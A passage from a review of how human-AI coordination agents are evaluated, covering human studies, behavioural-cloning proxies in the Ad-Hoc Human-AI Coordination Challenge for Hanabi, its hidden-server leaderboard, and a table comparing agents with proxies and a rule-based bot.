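A study with people is affordable once but hard to repeat during development. Wang and colleagues paid each participant about 59 yuan, or roughly 8,500 yuan for the 145 with valid data, and got 145 games per agent in each kitchen. ZSC-Eval plays 50 games with each of 20 partners for each of five training runs, a total of 5,000 games per method. It can be rerun after every change. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* tested their agents with both a proxy and people. The first paid its 73 participants an average of $19.46 an hour.

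The choice of human partners can change the result, just as the choice of artificial partners can. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two Hanabi agents with human experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. All of them played with a range of people under random usernames, and the agents sometimes delayed their moves to hide their speed. Both agents scored higher than the experts overall, but the experts had a clear lead when the partner was another expert. The groups were small and the margins of error large, but a study that recruited only expert partners might have reached the opposite conclusion.

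Proxies make human-like tests repeatable. The usual technique is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict what a person did next in recorded games. One unusual move can lead the proxy into a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it plays badly and makes the situation even more unusual. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* measured this problem in Hanabi. Cloned players trained on more than 100,000 two-player games still lost all their lives, and so scored zero, in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves. In the three-player version, clones trained on about 46,500 games scored zero in 66% and 76% of games.

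The challenge's organisers repaired the clones by letting them practise through self-play while penalising them for departing from the human style. The training loss was

(1 − λ) × L(self-play) + λ × KL(clone, proxy)

where L is the ordinary training loss, KL measures how far the proxy's choices differ from the clone's, and λ was between 0.1 and 0.3. After this practice the proxies scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games. They also still played in a recognisably human way. The two-player proxies predicted 63% of people's moves in games they hadn't seen, compared with 66% and 71% for the clones, and they gave hints about as often as people do. When the organisers set λ to zero, the agents lost the human conventions and played much worse with the proxies.

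The organisers keep the proxies on their own server to stop designers from fitting their agents to the test. A team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games, and the results go on a public leaderboard. This prevents the kind of tuning described earlier for E3T, which is still possible with ZSC-Eval because its code and list of events are public.

Hidden partners can still be familiar to entrants, because the organisers released 3,079 of the recorded games for training, and the same community's play shaped the proxies. This is deliberate, since the challenge is to cooperate with those players. Some of the organisers' own entries are even closer to the proxies. One uses the same training method and a similar network, although it had only the released games and a different seed. In this case, a shared method helped much less than general skill. That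 entry averaged 12.76 points in the two-player game, while OBL, which uses no human data, averaged 21.04, the highest score of any entry.

The leaderboard also shows that an agent can predict people's moves well and still play badly with them. Among the two-player entries, the clone trained on the released games was the best at predicting human moves but the worst partner, averaging 2.12 points. An agent trained as a best response to such a clone was far worse at predicting human moves but averaged 19.41 points.

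The main limitation is that the proxies cover a narrow range of play. Each player count has only two proxies, which play so similarly that they cooperate well with each other. All the recorded games follow one family of conventions, known as H-group, though players mix its techniques in different ways. The organisers have not yet tested the proxies in games with people, which they call the ultimate validation.

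Chirra and colleagues show how much a second kind of partner can add to an evaluation. They tested several agents with the challenge's two-player proxies and with Will-Hanabi, the rule-based bot mentioned earlier, which also follows H-group conventions. The programs in the table had no description of those conventions.

| Agent | With other seeds of its own method | With the human proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
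|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a large entropy bonus | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| OBL, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |

OBL and the programs score almost the same when paired with the proxies, but nearly ten points apart when paired with Will-Hanabi. Both kinds of partner are independent of the agents' training and represent the same community of players, yet a test with only the proxies would have missed the difference. Will-Hanabi applies a fixed set of rules and may handle departures from them less well than the people who use them, so a low score with it doesn't prove that an agent would fail with those people.

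The artificial partners in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* behave broadly like real players but vary less. A planned study with human players will test whether agents that rank highly in cross-play also rank highly with people.
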